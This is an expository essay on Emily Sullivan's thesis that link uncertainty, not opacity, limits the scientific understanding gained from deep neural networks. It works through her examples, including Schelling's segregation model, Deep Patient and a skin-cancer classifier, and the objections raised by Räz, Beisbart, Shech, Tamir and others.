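# Responses to Emily Sullivan's link uncertainty thesis on opaque models

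## Sullivan's argument that weak evidence, not opacity, limits understanding

Many philosophers of science think that simple, idealized models give more understanding than complex ones, because they are easier to grasp and show more plainly which factors make a difference to an outcome. Yet a growing number of scientists use deep neural networks, which are many-layered models whose numerical weights are fitted to data. They use them to classify images, predict illness and draw inferences from very large datasets, sometimes more accurately than with competing methods. These networks are opaque, meaning that the steps from input to output are largely inaccessible to their users. If understanding the world with a model requires understanding the model, these scientists seem to be giving up understanding for accuracy.

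*Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, by the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022; first published online in 2019), argues that this trade is not necessary. In her view, understanding is mainly limited by link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target, the phenomenon people use the model to study. An opaque network can help scientists understand its target if the evidence for the link is good, and a model as simple as a board game can fail to help them if that evidence is poor. In the slides for a later talk, *Link Uncertainty and ML*, Sullivan contrasts her view with what she calls the opacity hypothesis, which holds that a model's hidden inner workings themselves prevent understanding. She describes the real problem as external, since the missing evidence lies outside the model.

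### Two things to understand

A deep neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in numbers for the color and other properties of each pixel, the last layer gives the classification, and one to hundreds of hidden layers sit between them. Each hidden layer is made of nodes, which multiply every value from the previous layer by a weight, add the products and a constant (the bias), and apply a non-linear function to the sum. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and function f, a node's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Engineers choose the number of layers and nodes, the function and the form of the data, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random. During training, the computer compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, traces the error back through the layers and shifts each weight a little to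 reduce it. After many rounds, the engineers test the network on new data. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and its makers cannot say why training produced these values and not others.

Sullivan separates ignorance about a model from ignorance about the phenomenon it is used to study. Someone who wants to know how a model works needs to know its algorithm, inputs and expected outputs, and can ignore whether it resembles anything in the world. Sullivan asks how much someone needs to know about a model to understand a phenomenon with it. She starts from the view that explanation aims at understanding, so she is mainly concerned with explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is the case by grasping an explanation of it. She does not commit to a particular theory of explanation or understanding.

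### Schelling's checkerboard

Her first example is a model of segregation that does not use a neural network. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) studied what residential patterns could result when individuals act on preferences about their neighbors. He placed two kinds of counters at random on a grid and left some squares empty. In Sullivan's version of the rule, a counter moves to the closest free square if more than 70% of the adjacent counters are of the other kind. The moves continue until no counter meets this condition, and the board ends up segregated.

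Schelling's own figures differ slightly. On a board of 208 squares, with counters that needed half their neighbors to be like themselves, the average share of like neighbors rose from about 50% to 80% or more. When he lowered the requirement to about a third, counters ended up with fewer than one and a half like neighbors for every unlike one, compared with four or more at the higher requirement, and he called the resulting segregation slight. The 30% rule therefore produces a milder pattern than the one that made the model famous, but Sullivan's argument does not depend on the exact threshold.

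Schelling's model applies to cities only if the counters are read as people of different races, the empty squares as vacant houses and the rule as a preference about neighbors. Read this way, it shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could cause a phenomenon, as distinct from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does cause it. Schelling set aside organized discrimination and sorting by income, but he said he was not claiming that either was less powerful than individual choice, and he allowed that individual choice might rank only third among the three.

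Sullivan argues that a how-actually explanation requires evidence that people have such preferences and that these preferences drive where they move. By her account, no such evidence existed in 1971, so link uncertainty was high and the model could not explain segregation in any actual city. She cites two later studies by the geographer William Clark, beginning with *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (Clark 1991), as a first and limited confirmation that preferences are an actual cause.

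Surveys provided more evidence. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) reviews an early Detroit study in which researchers showed residents cards depicting neighborhoods with different racial mixes. Black residents generally preferred an even mix, and white residents generally preferred nearly all-white neighborhoods. In Los Angeles, interviewers asked people to fill in an ideal neighborhood around their own home. Sixty percent of Black respondents wanted at least three of the eight adjacent households to be of their own group, as did 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents. These preferences are at least as strong as the mild ones that interested Schelling. But Clark and Fossett acknowledge that neither those who stress preferences nor those who stress discrimination can measure the effect of either in real cities.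 The surveys therefore reduced link uncertainty without eliminating it, because they support the model's assumption about what people want more firmly than its explanation of segregation.

Sullivan emphasizes that the improvement came from researchers asking people about their neighborhoods, not from learning anything new about how the model works. If they had found instead that all segregation came from institutional racism, the same model would have explained no actual segregation. She adds that the evidence does not make the model redundant, because the model still gives insight into why a population with these preferences is likely to become segregated.

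### Implementation black boxes

Unlike Schelling's model, a neural network is hard to follow, so Sullivan has to show that its hidden parts are the kind scientists don't need to understand. She introduces the implementation black box, a part of a model for which people know what it does but not how it does it.

Sullivan argues that whether a black box does harm depends on the question someone is asking. Her example is a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A recursive program expands this into 7 times the factorial of 6, expands that into 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1, and only then multiplies. An iterative program keeps a running product and multiplies as it goes. Both return the same number. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist who uses the model to explain a climate pattern does not need to know which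 program it contains, but an engineer who wants to check the state of the calculation halfway through does, because only the iterative program allows it.

Schelling's model also has black boxes. One can run it with coins on a board or in any programming language, and the explanation of segregation stays the same. Nobody can say beforehand which coins will move or in what order, and the order changes from run to run. The explanation still holds because it depends on the pattern that emerges, not on how any single coin moves.

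Sullivan makes an exception for cases where people know only a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks their prospects of understanding anything with such a model are poor. If people knew only that Schelling's model turns a mixed board into a segregated one, it would be hard for them to use it to explain segregation in terms of individual preferences, or to explain anything else. Background knowledge can make up for the missing information. For example, a sealed box that computes factorials doesn't limit the understanding of someone who already knows what a factorial is. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan puts the condition in terms of goals. People must know what an algorithm is for, but they need not know how it reaches that goal.

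Sullivan denies that deep neural networks are total black boxes in this sense. Engineers know a network's general structure, the procedure that trained it and the statistical principles behind the tests it passed. They can also indirectly check a finished network. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the regions of an image that most influenced its classification, and can expose a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Such maps are only approximate, and much of the detail remains hidden. But Sullivan holds that the maps and the rest of what engineers know are together enough "to open the door to understanding the phenomenon."

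### Three networks compared

She then compares three medical and psychological networks that she takes to be equally opaque. If opacity set the limit on understanding, people should gain about the same amount from each.

The network with the best-supported link identifies skin cancer. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained it on 129,450 images and tested it against at least 21 dermatologists on photographs of growths already diagnosed by biopsy. It performed on a par with the dermatologists and better than their average. Doctors already judge moles by how they look, and a large body of research ties appearance to melanoma. Sullivan argues that the network can therefore help a doctor understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and can turn up new visual patterns for researchers to investigate.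 Its training images showed mostly white skin, which makes it unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan treats this as narrowing the population that the network helps doctors understand, as often happens in medicine.

Deep Patient, a network that predicts illness from hospital records, is Sullivan's middle case. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained it on the records of 704,587 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It condenses each patient's history into 500 numbers, which separate classifiers use to estimate the chance of each of 78 diseases within a year. On 76,214 test patients the accuracy was 93%, against 81% for predictions from the raw records. The network did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

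Medical knowledge guided the network's design. The team left out HIV, for example, because it depends heavily on behavior that the records do not include. But doctors know much less about why particular patients develop particular diseases than about what melanoma looks like. The network also predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, which suggests that it partly tracks something other than disease. Miotto and colleagues explain that it received only the number of times a patient took each laboratory test, not the results, and that this number is a poor sign of diabetes because doctors screen for it at routine checkups. Sullivan infers that the network relies in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. She concludes that, for now, it offers how-possibly explanations, showing how one model could predict many diseases and identifying correlations worth studying. Clinical trials, long-term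 studies of patients or further statistical models could strengthen the link and so improve the understanding of disease that doctors gain from the network.

Of Sullivan's examples, the one with the weakest link is a face-recognition network. Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites. Given five images each of a gay person and a straight person, the network identified which was which in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Kosinski and Wang report that two other teams have replicated the study with their own data. Sullivan objects to the researchers' use of the result as support for a theory that sexual orientation stems from exposure to hormones in the womb, which would leave traces in the face. She does not dispute the network's accuracy. Many of the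 cues the network picked up, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, have nothing to do with hormones. The study also treats orientation as fixed and binary, and it assumes that people who are openly gay online are representative of all gay people. Sullivan reads existing research as evidence against the theory or against the role it gives to facial features.

So the network gives no understanding of why orientations differ. At most it shows that people's photographs can be used to predict how they describe their orientation, and Sullivan notes that some critics doubt even this. Yet she thinks the same network, just as opaque, could have helped explain the origins of sexual orientation if the surrounding evidence had supported such an explanation.

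### The argument in steps

Sullivan does not number her premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. People can understand a phenomenon with a model without knowing how the model carries out its task, as long as they know more about it than its inputs and outputs.
2. Engineers know more than that about deep neural networks.
3. The melanoma network, Deep Patient and the face-recognition network are equally opaque.
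4. They nevertheless provide different amounts of understanding of their targets.
5. A feature that all three share to the same degree cannot account for this difference.
6. The three differ in link uncertainty, and the greater the link uncertainty, the less understanding they provide.
7. Therefore link uncertainty, and not opacity, is what primarily limits understanding with deep neural networks.

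Two of her critics later split the conclusion into two claims, which they called the Negative Thesis and the Positive Thesis. The Negative Thesis is that understanding phenomena with a model does not require understanding the model better than we now do. The word "now" matters because Sullivan never says that scientists could learn from a network while knowing nothing about it. The Positive Thesis is that understanding phenomena with a model requires a suitable link between the model and the phenomenon. Most of the objections concern the Negative Thesis, but the Positive Thesis also raises the question of what exactly the link should connect.

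Sullivan acknowledges several limits to her account. It does not specify how much evidence makes a link adequate, only that a stronger link allows more understanding, and she leaves open whether models that explain mathematical or structural facts need empirical evidence at all. Some networks may not answer any explanatory question. One that reads handwritten digits, for example, may be useful only for prediction, though in her view opacity would not be the reason. Models in general may also prove to be temporary tools, which scientists can discard once they have the evidence. Even then, she replies, scientists would not have improved their grasp of the phenomenon by learning more about a model's inner workings.

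Sullivan narrows the claim further in a later reply to critics. She writes that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, and that she never meant to specify which details of a network people must know. Her "more modest" goals were to show that which details matter depends on the target, and that in actual cases scientists generally know enough about a network that the remaining problem lies outside it.

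Her last reservation is about inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. A wrong diagnosis can injure a patient, and both Schelling's model and the face-recognition network can reinforce harmful stereotypes. Sullivan raises the question of how much such risks should affect the understanding that people can claim to get from a model, but she does not try to settle it.

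## Whether scientists must understand the network itself

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who split Sullivan's conclusion into two theses, don't dispute the Positive Thesis in their 2022 reply but attack the Negative Thesis, starting with her comparison of the three networks. They accept that opacity cannot explain why equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, but deny that opacity is therefore harmless. Suppose three plants get the same small amount of water and different amounts of light. If the one in the best light grows tallest, light matters, but all three might have grown taller with more water. To test whether opacity limits understanding, Sullivan would have to compare models with equally good links and different degrees of opacity, which she doesn't do.

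The Negative Thesis therefore depends on Sullivan's other argument, that the hidden parts of a network are implementation black boxes and that engineers know enough about the rest.

### A function nobody can write down

Sullivan's factorial program is harmless because people already know the function it computes. Räz and Beisbart argue that they don't know a neural network's function in this way. Their example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits. The standard dataset for this task has 60,000 labeled images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. If every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

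2^(28 × 28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236.

The function f assigns the correct digit to each image of a digit. People have written down its values for 70,000 images. Most other possible images show no digit, but those that do are far too many to label, and there is no short rule for generating the answers like the one for factorials. The trained network computes another function, f̂, which agrees with f on nearly all the test images. Engineers can look up every weight in the network, but they sometimes cannot predict how its output will change when an image changes slightly.

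Sullivan can reply that she requires people to know what an algorithm is for, not how it works. Anyone who can read knows what the digit classifier is for and can check an answer by looking. That is enough to use the classifier, but less clearly enough to explain something with it. Schelling's explanation of segregation can leave out how individual coins move, but it cites the rule they follow, which he chose himself. Räz and Beisbart point out that training, rather than a person, produces the corresponding rules in a network, and these involve too many parameters for people to state or reason with.

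They borrow a term for this from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system as a whole carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays, for example, can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would find that error by reading the code.

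A system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel argues that deep neural networks lack functional transparency. Engineers know how the learning algorithm works and could trace an image through every node of a smaller network, but they still would not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each node contributed.

Creel argues against philosophers of computer simulation who think scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they cannot get it. She does not discuss Sullivan, but her analysis helps to show where Räz and Beisbart disagree with Sullivan. Most of what Sullivan says engineers know, such as the training procedure and the statistical principles behind it, concerns the learning algorithm, whereas Räz and Beisbart are asking about the algorithm that the network has learned.

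Creel also gives Sullivan some support, because she holds that one kind of transparency, or even part of one, can be enough for a particular purpose. A lack of functional transparency also cannot be the whole problem. Someone who doesn't know whether a factorial program is recursive or iterative doesn't know exactly which algorithm it carries out either, but they can do without that knowledge because they know the function it computes. For the digit classifier, knowledge of the function is missing.

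### How much saliency maps reveal

Sullivan thinks saliency maps supply some of the missing knowledge. For an image with pixels x₁ to xₙ, a basic saliency map shows the derivative ∂f̂/∂xᵢ for each pixel, which measures how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Räz and Beisbart object that each map applies only to one image and its close neighbors. Two images that look very similar can have quite different maps. Researchers could collect many maps and generalize from them, but for a highly non-linear network they might need an unmanageable number.

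The maps can also be unreliable for a single image. Räz and Beisbart cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who reasoned that a map should change if someone scrambles the network's learned weights or its training data. A map that stays much the same can't be showing what the network learned, and some widely used methods failed this test. Räz and Beisbart accept that a map can expose a fault, but a map that looks right does not guarantee that the network is sound.

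Some methods can reveal something about a whole category rather than a single image. Creel describes how Google researchers started with a picture of random noise and repeatedly used an image classifier to choose which of two small changes made it look more like a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had parts of arms attached, probably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting the weight. This did not show the researchers how the network combines arms with everything else it responds to.

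Sullivan later conceded a good deal on this point in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She says that most interpretability methods, if not all, can mislead to some degree, and that saliency maps can look the same for different classes. She recognizes an internal problem of opacity as well as the external one. Suppose researchers conclude that a network would not have classified a mole as melanoma without a certain pattern of pigment. They have to check that this is true of the network before they can ask whether the pattern is linked to melanoma.

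Sullivan says the researchers used saliency maps to discover that the face-recognition network relied on grooming, and she counts this against the network's link to the hormone theory. So some of the evidence about the link came from examining the network.

### Success for the wrong reasons

Räz and Beisbart's main objection concerns what counts as understanding. They find that the networks in Sullivan's examples predict accurately, offer how-possibly explanations, and suggest hypotheses for researchers to pursue. These achievements can contribute to explanatory understanding, but Räz and Beisbart think they fall well short of it. They even doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation, because showing how one model could predict many diseases answers a question about prediction without identifying a possible cause of any disease.

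They do allow that networks can add to objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to each other. A biologist who sorts organisms into species understands them better without yet explaining anything, and a network that finds correlations can help in a similar way. They consider the Negative Thesis plausible but weak if understanding requires only this, and false if it requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

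Sullivan herself says that most networks provide only how-possibly explanations, so the two sides mainly disagree about what else scientists need. Räz and Beisbart think scientists need both better evidence for the link and knowledge of why the network succeeds.

To show that scientists lacked this knowledge, they cite a 2017 experiment by the computer scientist Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. The team took standard sets of labeled images, shuffled the labels at random and trained networks on them. The networks memorized the assigned labels for the training images but failed on new images, since there was no pattern to learn. Yet when the labels were correct, networks of the same kind learned patterns that carried over to new images.

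This was puzzling because statisticians had traditionally explained success on new data by a model's limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of models can fit under any labeling. A network that can memorize random labels has a very large capacity, so such measures don't explain why it also succeeds on new data when trained on correct labels. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues reported significant progress but no full mathematical account. In a review from the same year, Berner and colleagues found that theorists understood the matter better than before, but mostly for simplified models. The Negative Thesis is about what scientists understand now, so this part of the objection could weaken as the theory improves.

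Räz and Beisbart infer that some networks probably succeed for the wrong reasons. A network may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in its data but misleads people about causes. Their example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) discusses the same case in more detail. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a more readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied current interpretability methods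 to the network itself.

Räz and Beisbart consider a model that predicts well overall but is systematically wrong about some patients a poor tool for understanding. Sullivan attributes the failure to link uncertainty, because the data rested on an assumption that patients unlikely to die in the hospital would also be unlikely to die at home. In her reply to other critics, she adds that the model had found a real empirical link, but not to what doctors wanted to know.

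Sullivan's diagnosis fits this error better. Räz and Beisbart hope for theorems that limit how large a network's error can be on new data, and they think a network with such a guarantee would be unlikely to rely on spurious correlations. Such a theorem needs assumptions about where the new data come from. If they came from the same hospitals, with the same treatment, the asthma pattern would hold there too, and the network could meet the guarantee while still making the mistake.

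Yet the case also comes close to the comparison missing from Sullivan's original argument. Researchers trained an opaque model and a readable one on the same data and discovered the problem by reading the second. Transparency made a difference, though by exposing a bad link. Sullivan says the network's opacity was a greater barrier because link uncertainty was high.

Räz and Beisbart anticipate the reply that a network's reliance on spurious features is just a form of link uncertainty. They answer that facts about which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, are facts about the network itself. They also argue that link uncertainty cannot be neatly separated from ignorance about the model. Scientists who reduce link uncertainty usually learn something about the model, and scientists who know something about the target can reduce link uncertainty by understanding the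 model better. They conclude that the truth of the Positive Thesis undermines the Negative Thesis.

That conclusion is too strong. Examining a model may not be the only way to test its link to the target. Records of asthma patients treated at home, for example, could have revealed the same mistake. But the overlap is a reason not to treat opacity as a separate matter that scientists can set aside while they work on the link.

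### Beisbart's conditions for explanatory understanding

Räz and Beisbart avoided committing themselves to one theory of explanatory understanding. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), tries to state what it requires in terms that supporters of rival theories could accept. He imagines scientists who train an ordinary network without using much knowledge of the subject and learn from its output that something is the case. To understand why it is the case, they must meet five conditions:

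- Explanation: they have an argument that leads to the fact in question, contains no irrelevant information and includes something explanatory, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- Correctness: the explanation is true, or at least fits the data in the respects that matter most.
- Acceptance: they believe the explanation or accept it in some weaker way.
- Abilities: they can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.
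- Justification: they have good reasons for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to weather forecasting. Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of 32 networks to predict four variables, including the temperature two meters above the ground, across the whole globe. The networks received data from two earlier times, along with some information about topography and sunlight. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model, although the researchers had used almost no meteorology to build them. Beisbart restates such a forecast as an argument:

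1. At time t₀, the input variables X have the values x.
2. At a later time t, the output variables Y depend on X in the way specified by the function f that the network computes.
3. Therefore, at t, Y has the values f(x).

The argument yields a weather prediction, but its second premise is not a known law and does not name a cause or describe a mechanism. It might break down into premises that do, but scientists who have only trained and run the network cannot tell. Conventional weather simulations differ because programmers build in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general. Scientists who want to explain a thunderstorm face a further problem. The network gives them a grid of numbers in which the storm appears as a pattern, and many of those numbers have nothing to do with the storm.

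The other conditions are hard to meet without an explanation. A good record of forecasts gives scientists reason to accept the second premise. They may also have reason to think that the network contains the correct explanation, but Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is oneself. With practice they might learn to anticipate the network's predictions, which he counts as a degree of objectual understanding. They could also change the inputs and run the network again, but he says any understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. This standard is demanding, since meteorologists also need computers to work out what their equations imply, although they do know the equations.

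In one of Beisbart's examples, scientists did find an explanation inside a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets. They then recovered Newton's law of gravitation using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces what part of a network computes. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", meaning that the researchers could tell that the network contained an explanation only because they had used explanatory knowledge to build it.

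The slogan somewhat understates the result. The researchers did not put in the law of gravitation, and Beisbart acknowledges that recovering it was a significant achievement. Besides running the network, they had to work out what part of it was computing. This supports the view that explanatory understanding requires some knowledge of the network. Beisbart leaves open whether success across an extremely broad range of cases could justify the belief that a network contains an explanation, even without such prior knowledge. He thinks the networks of 2025 were too narrow for this.

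### How networks can still help

Beisbart still thinks that networks can help scientists understand a subject. They can reveal connections within it and so improve objectual understanding, and scientists can use them to find pieces of an explanation. His main example of this second use is a climate study by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), who used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They ran it with and without human influence on the Earth's energy balance, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This suggests that human activity is at least a partial cause of the warming. Beisbart thinks that scientists could do the same with a neural network.

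The method works only if the model tracks the relevant relationship correctly and no cause omitted from the model changes at the same time as the input. Even then, it identifies a cause but not the mechanism. But Beisbart notes that researchers can use it without detailed knowledge of the model's inner workings. He and Sullivan largely agree about this kind of understanding.

He still denies that link uncertainty is the central obstacle to explanatory understanding. Scientists might have strong evidence that a weather network tracks real correlations without knowing whether it contains an explanation. He calls that question independent of link uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with his and Räz's earlier claim that knowledge of the model and knowledge of the link cannot be separated. He also doesn't think the obstacle is simply that the computation is too complex to follow. Scientists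 may be unable to follow a large simulation but still know which laws it contains. With a network, they lack a higher-level description of what it does in terms of the target rather than nodes and weights.

Sullivan has since come close to this view. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she describes two steps for getting from a network to a claim about the world. An interpretability method first translates the weights into features that people can recognize, and researchers then connect those features to the target. She allows that opacity may start to matter when nobody knows how to make the translation.

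## What the uncertain link is supposed to connect

Räz and Beisbart did not challenge the Positive Thesis. Other critics also agree that something is missing between a neural network and the world, but they dispute Sullivan's account of what it is. Her original wording leaves room for this dispute. Sullivan writes that scientists establish the link with evidence connecting the "causes or dependencies" that a model uncovers to those at work in the target. Schelling's model of segregation gives them a cause to connect, because the rule for moving the counters represents a preference that leads people to move. A neural network provides only dependencies, patterns in which one thing varies with another, and a dependency can hold for many reasons.

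### Deep Patient and ordinary diabetes

Deep Patient is a network that predicts illness from hospital records. Miotto and colleagues first trained it without specifying which diseases to predict. They blanked out random parts of each layer's input, which for the first layer was the patients' records, and trained the layer to restore them. A layer can do this only by learning which entries tend to occur together.

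For each disease, the team measured the chance that the classifier would rank a patient who later received the diagnosis above one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.773 across all the diseases and scored 0.907 for diabetes with complications, the best of the ten results the team highlighted. High blood pressure and diabetes without complications both scored below 0.6.

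The network had counts of each patient's laboratory tests but not the results, such as the high blood sugar that reveals diabetes. Sullivan took the failure as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to test. If she is right, the same problem may affect its successes. A count that is useless when everyone takes the test could be informative when doctors test only the patients they are worried about, so the high score for diabetes with complications may partly reflect doctors' worries. Miotto and colleagues did not check this.

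### Which details of a model matter

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, agree with Sullivan that some details of a model are as irrelevant to understanding its target as the color of a map's ink. They introduce the term "functionally approximate irrelevance" for details that are more like a map's topological features, such as which places connect to which. Scientists can ignore these details only in the right circumstances. For example, if several interpretability methods pick out the same features of a network as most important, scientists need to know less about how it reaches its estimates.

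In a reply published in the same volume, Sullivan imagines a program that draws a map of the New York subway. The program succeeds only if the connections on the map match those of the subway, so she agrees that topology matters. But the program can compute the connections in different ways and express them as dots and lines or in mathematical notation, and these choices make no difference to representing the subway. Each step also has its own goal, which is part of the implementation of the whole program. She therefore sees no difference in kind between ink and topology, and holds that what matters depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the choice of programming language can matter to someone studying how a system behaves in use, because some languages rule out errors that others allow.

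Sullivan is right that no detail is irrelevant to every question, but the contrast that Shech and Tamir draw returns once the question is fixed. A subway rider doesn't have to check the ink on the map but does have to trust the connections it shows. For someone who wants to know why people develop diabetes, Deep Patient's programming language is like the ink, while the network's reliance on test counts is not. Sullivan allows that the importance of different features is more relevant than coding language to reducing link uncertainty, so the two sides differ mostly over whether to call this a second kind of irrelevance or a fact about the target.

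Shech and Tamir differ more from Sullivan over which methods to use. They hold that directly analyzing a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the target, as well as reveal how the network organizes information. Sullivan treats interpretability methods as one of several ways to reduce link uncertainty, alongside comparisons with other models. Either approach might work for Deep Patient. Researchers could examine how much the network relies on test counts, or remove the counts from the records and retrain it.

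### When the data stand for the wrong thing

Shech and Tamir also find an ambiguity in link uncertainty. A link can fail empirically, because scientists lack evidence that the model is connected to its target, or representationally, because the model or the data do not adequately represent the target.

Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction. She counts the pneumonia model as a representational failure, but she suspects that the distinction does not change how opacity relates to understanding. She also doubts some of the suggested examples of representational failure, such as changes to an image's color values.

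For uncomplicated diabetes, the distinction is more useful than her reply suggests. The hospital's test counts could be perfectly accurate and still be a poor stand-in for blood sugar. The further studies Sullivan proposes could show whether a pattern the network has found holds up elsewhere, but they would not add the missing readings to its data. Miotto and colleagues propose adding those readings in future work. The two problems need different remedies, and describing both as a lack of evidence hides this.

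### Whether the data are the target

The third disagreement concerns what people understand when they learn from a network. Shech and Tamir propose that they understand relationships among the features that the data represent. On this view, a network can help people understand that certain features go together, but they should not expect it to explain what causes a feature to be predictive. For example, people could learn from Deep Patient that certain patterns in patients' records precede a diagnosis of diabetes without understanding how diabetes develops.

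Sullivan grants that this is sometimes the right description, but she objects that it makes the model the thing to be understood, when scientists use models to understand something else. The first half of this objection is not quite fair, because a relationship between blood tests and later diagnoses is a fact about patients and doctors in New York, and it would hold even if nobody had trained a network on their records. The second half is stronger, since medical researchers who find such a relationship usually want to know what explains it.

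To describe how a model helps them get there, Sullivan draws on earlier work with the philosopher Insa Lawler. Lawler and Sullivan, in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, distinguish two roles that a model can play:

- In a model explanation, the core content of the model is identical to the core of the explanation.
- In a model-induced explanation, building or using the model is a decisive part of arriving at the explanation, but the explanation need not contain the model's content.

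One of Lawler and Sullivan's examples is a model of foraging honeybees. Bees often leave a food source before filling their crops, the sacs in which they carry nectar, although one would expect them to take as much as they could. Biologists reproduced this behavior with a model in which bees maximize their energy efficiency rather than their rate of energy intake. Alternative models did not reproduce it. The successful model assumes an arbitrarily large population, no overlap between generations and constant selection pressure. The explanation includes none of these assumptions, only the claim that bees trade a fuller load for greater efficiency. Lawler and Sullivan conclude that the model led biologists to the explanation but is not itself the explanation. They conclude the same about models of fluids and rainbows that other philosophers had thought were explanatory on their own.

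This changes how to read Sullivan's original paper, which says that Schelling's model "still explains" segregation once researchers have established the link. In her reply, she says instead that a model induces an explanation, which makes understanding possible when combined with evidence from outside the model. The evidence then has to support a hypothesis about the world. For diabetes, the hypothesis might be that a certain combination of earlier illnesses damages the body's control of blood sugar, and doctors could test it without using Deep Patient again.

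The biologists who modeled the bees put a hypothesis about energy efficiency into their model and checked whether it produced the right behavior, but nobody put a hypothesis about diabetes into Deep Patient. Doctors who learned which entries in the records drove its predictions would still have to think of an explanation, and one doctor might take the same entries as evidence of a cause of disease while another took them as evidence of doctors' testing habits.

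### Neural networks as toy models

In 2023 Sullivan took up a more basic worry, that neural networks may not represent anything in the world. Many philosophers think that a model represents its target by being similar to it, and networks often seem unlike their targets. Shech and Tamir had pointed to the skin cancer network, whose designers shrank every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels. The network processed the pictures as arrays of numbers, which do not resemble moles.

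Sullivan answers that the same reasoning would rule out toy models, which are extremely simple, highly idealized models that still refer to something real. In Schelling's model, a standard example, moving costs nothing, institutional racism does not exist, and everyone acts on a single preference. No city is like this, yet many philosophers think we can learn something about cities from the model. Sullivan argues that neural networks, though complex, play much the same role, and she proposes two ways to account for what people learn from both kinds of model.

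Her first proposal uses the philosopher James Nguyen's account of representation, in which a model represents its target if people can use it to draw true conclusions about the target. To do so, they need a key that translates facts about the model into claims about the world. A color-inverted photograph of Barack Obama supports the same conclusions about him as an ordinary one, as long as the viewer knows to invert the colors again. The key for Schelling's model also weakens the claim, from segregation being inevitable on the board to a real city being susceptible to it. Similarly, if the skin cancer network classifies a mole as melanoma because of its pigment, doctors may conclude that such pigment is a possible sign of melanoma.

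The second proposal is for those who still think that representation requires similarity. They can treat a network's departures from reality as idealizations, which are false assumptions that may help people learn something true. Idealizations can enter at any stage, from the choice of data to the design of the network. For example, a simple design may treat a patient's symptoms as independent even when doctors know that one causes another. Sullivan suggests that opaque models fail to provide understanding when their idealizations fail, but she leaves the question of when they fail to later work.

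Deep Patient is a fairly clear case. It idealizes patients by recording how many tests they took but not the results. This fails for uncomplicated diabetes because the results are what distinguish the sick from the healthy. For diabetes with complications, the test counts predict well, but doctors still need the right key to interpret them. Doctors who read a large number of tests as a sign that a colleague was already worried may draw a true conclusion about the hospital, but if they read it as a sign of how the disease develops, their conclusion could be false. They cannot tell which reading is correct from the accuracy of the predictions.

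Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, agrees that idealization and interpretation are important but denies that scientists use networks as they use toy models. Scientists divide a toy model into parts and say what each part stands for, as Schelling did with counters and empty squares. When they use a network, they usually just read off its prediction. They have no agreed way to interpret the network's parts, and a single node may respond to several unrelated features.

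Sullivan partly answers this, since she does not require every weight to stand for something, as long as people can translate higher-level facts, such as which features contributed most to a classification. Kieval replies that the methods for finding such facts mainly explain what the network is doing. They may show that a network uses a feature of the target without giving scientists a model they can reason with. Reading off a prediction might be enough on a very permissive account of representation, but he worries that this would make the idea trivial.

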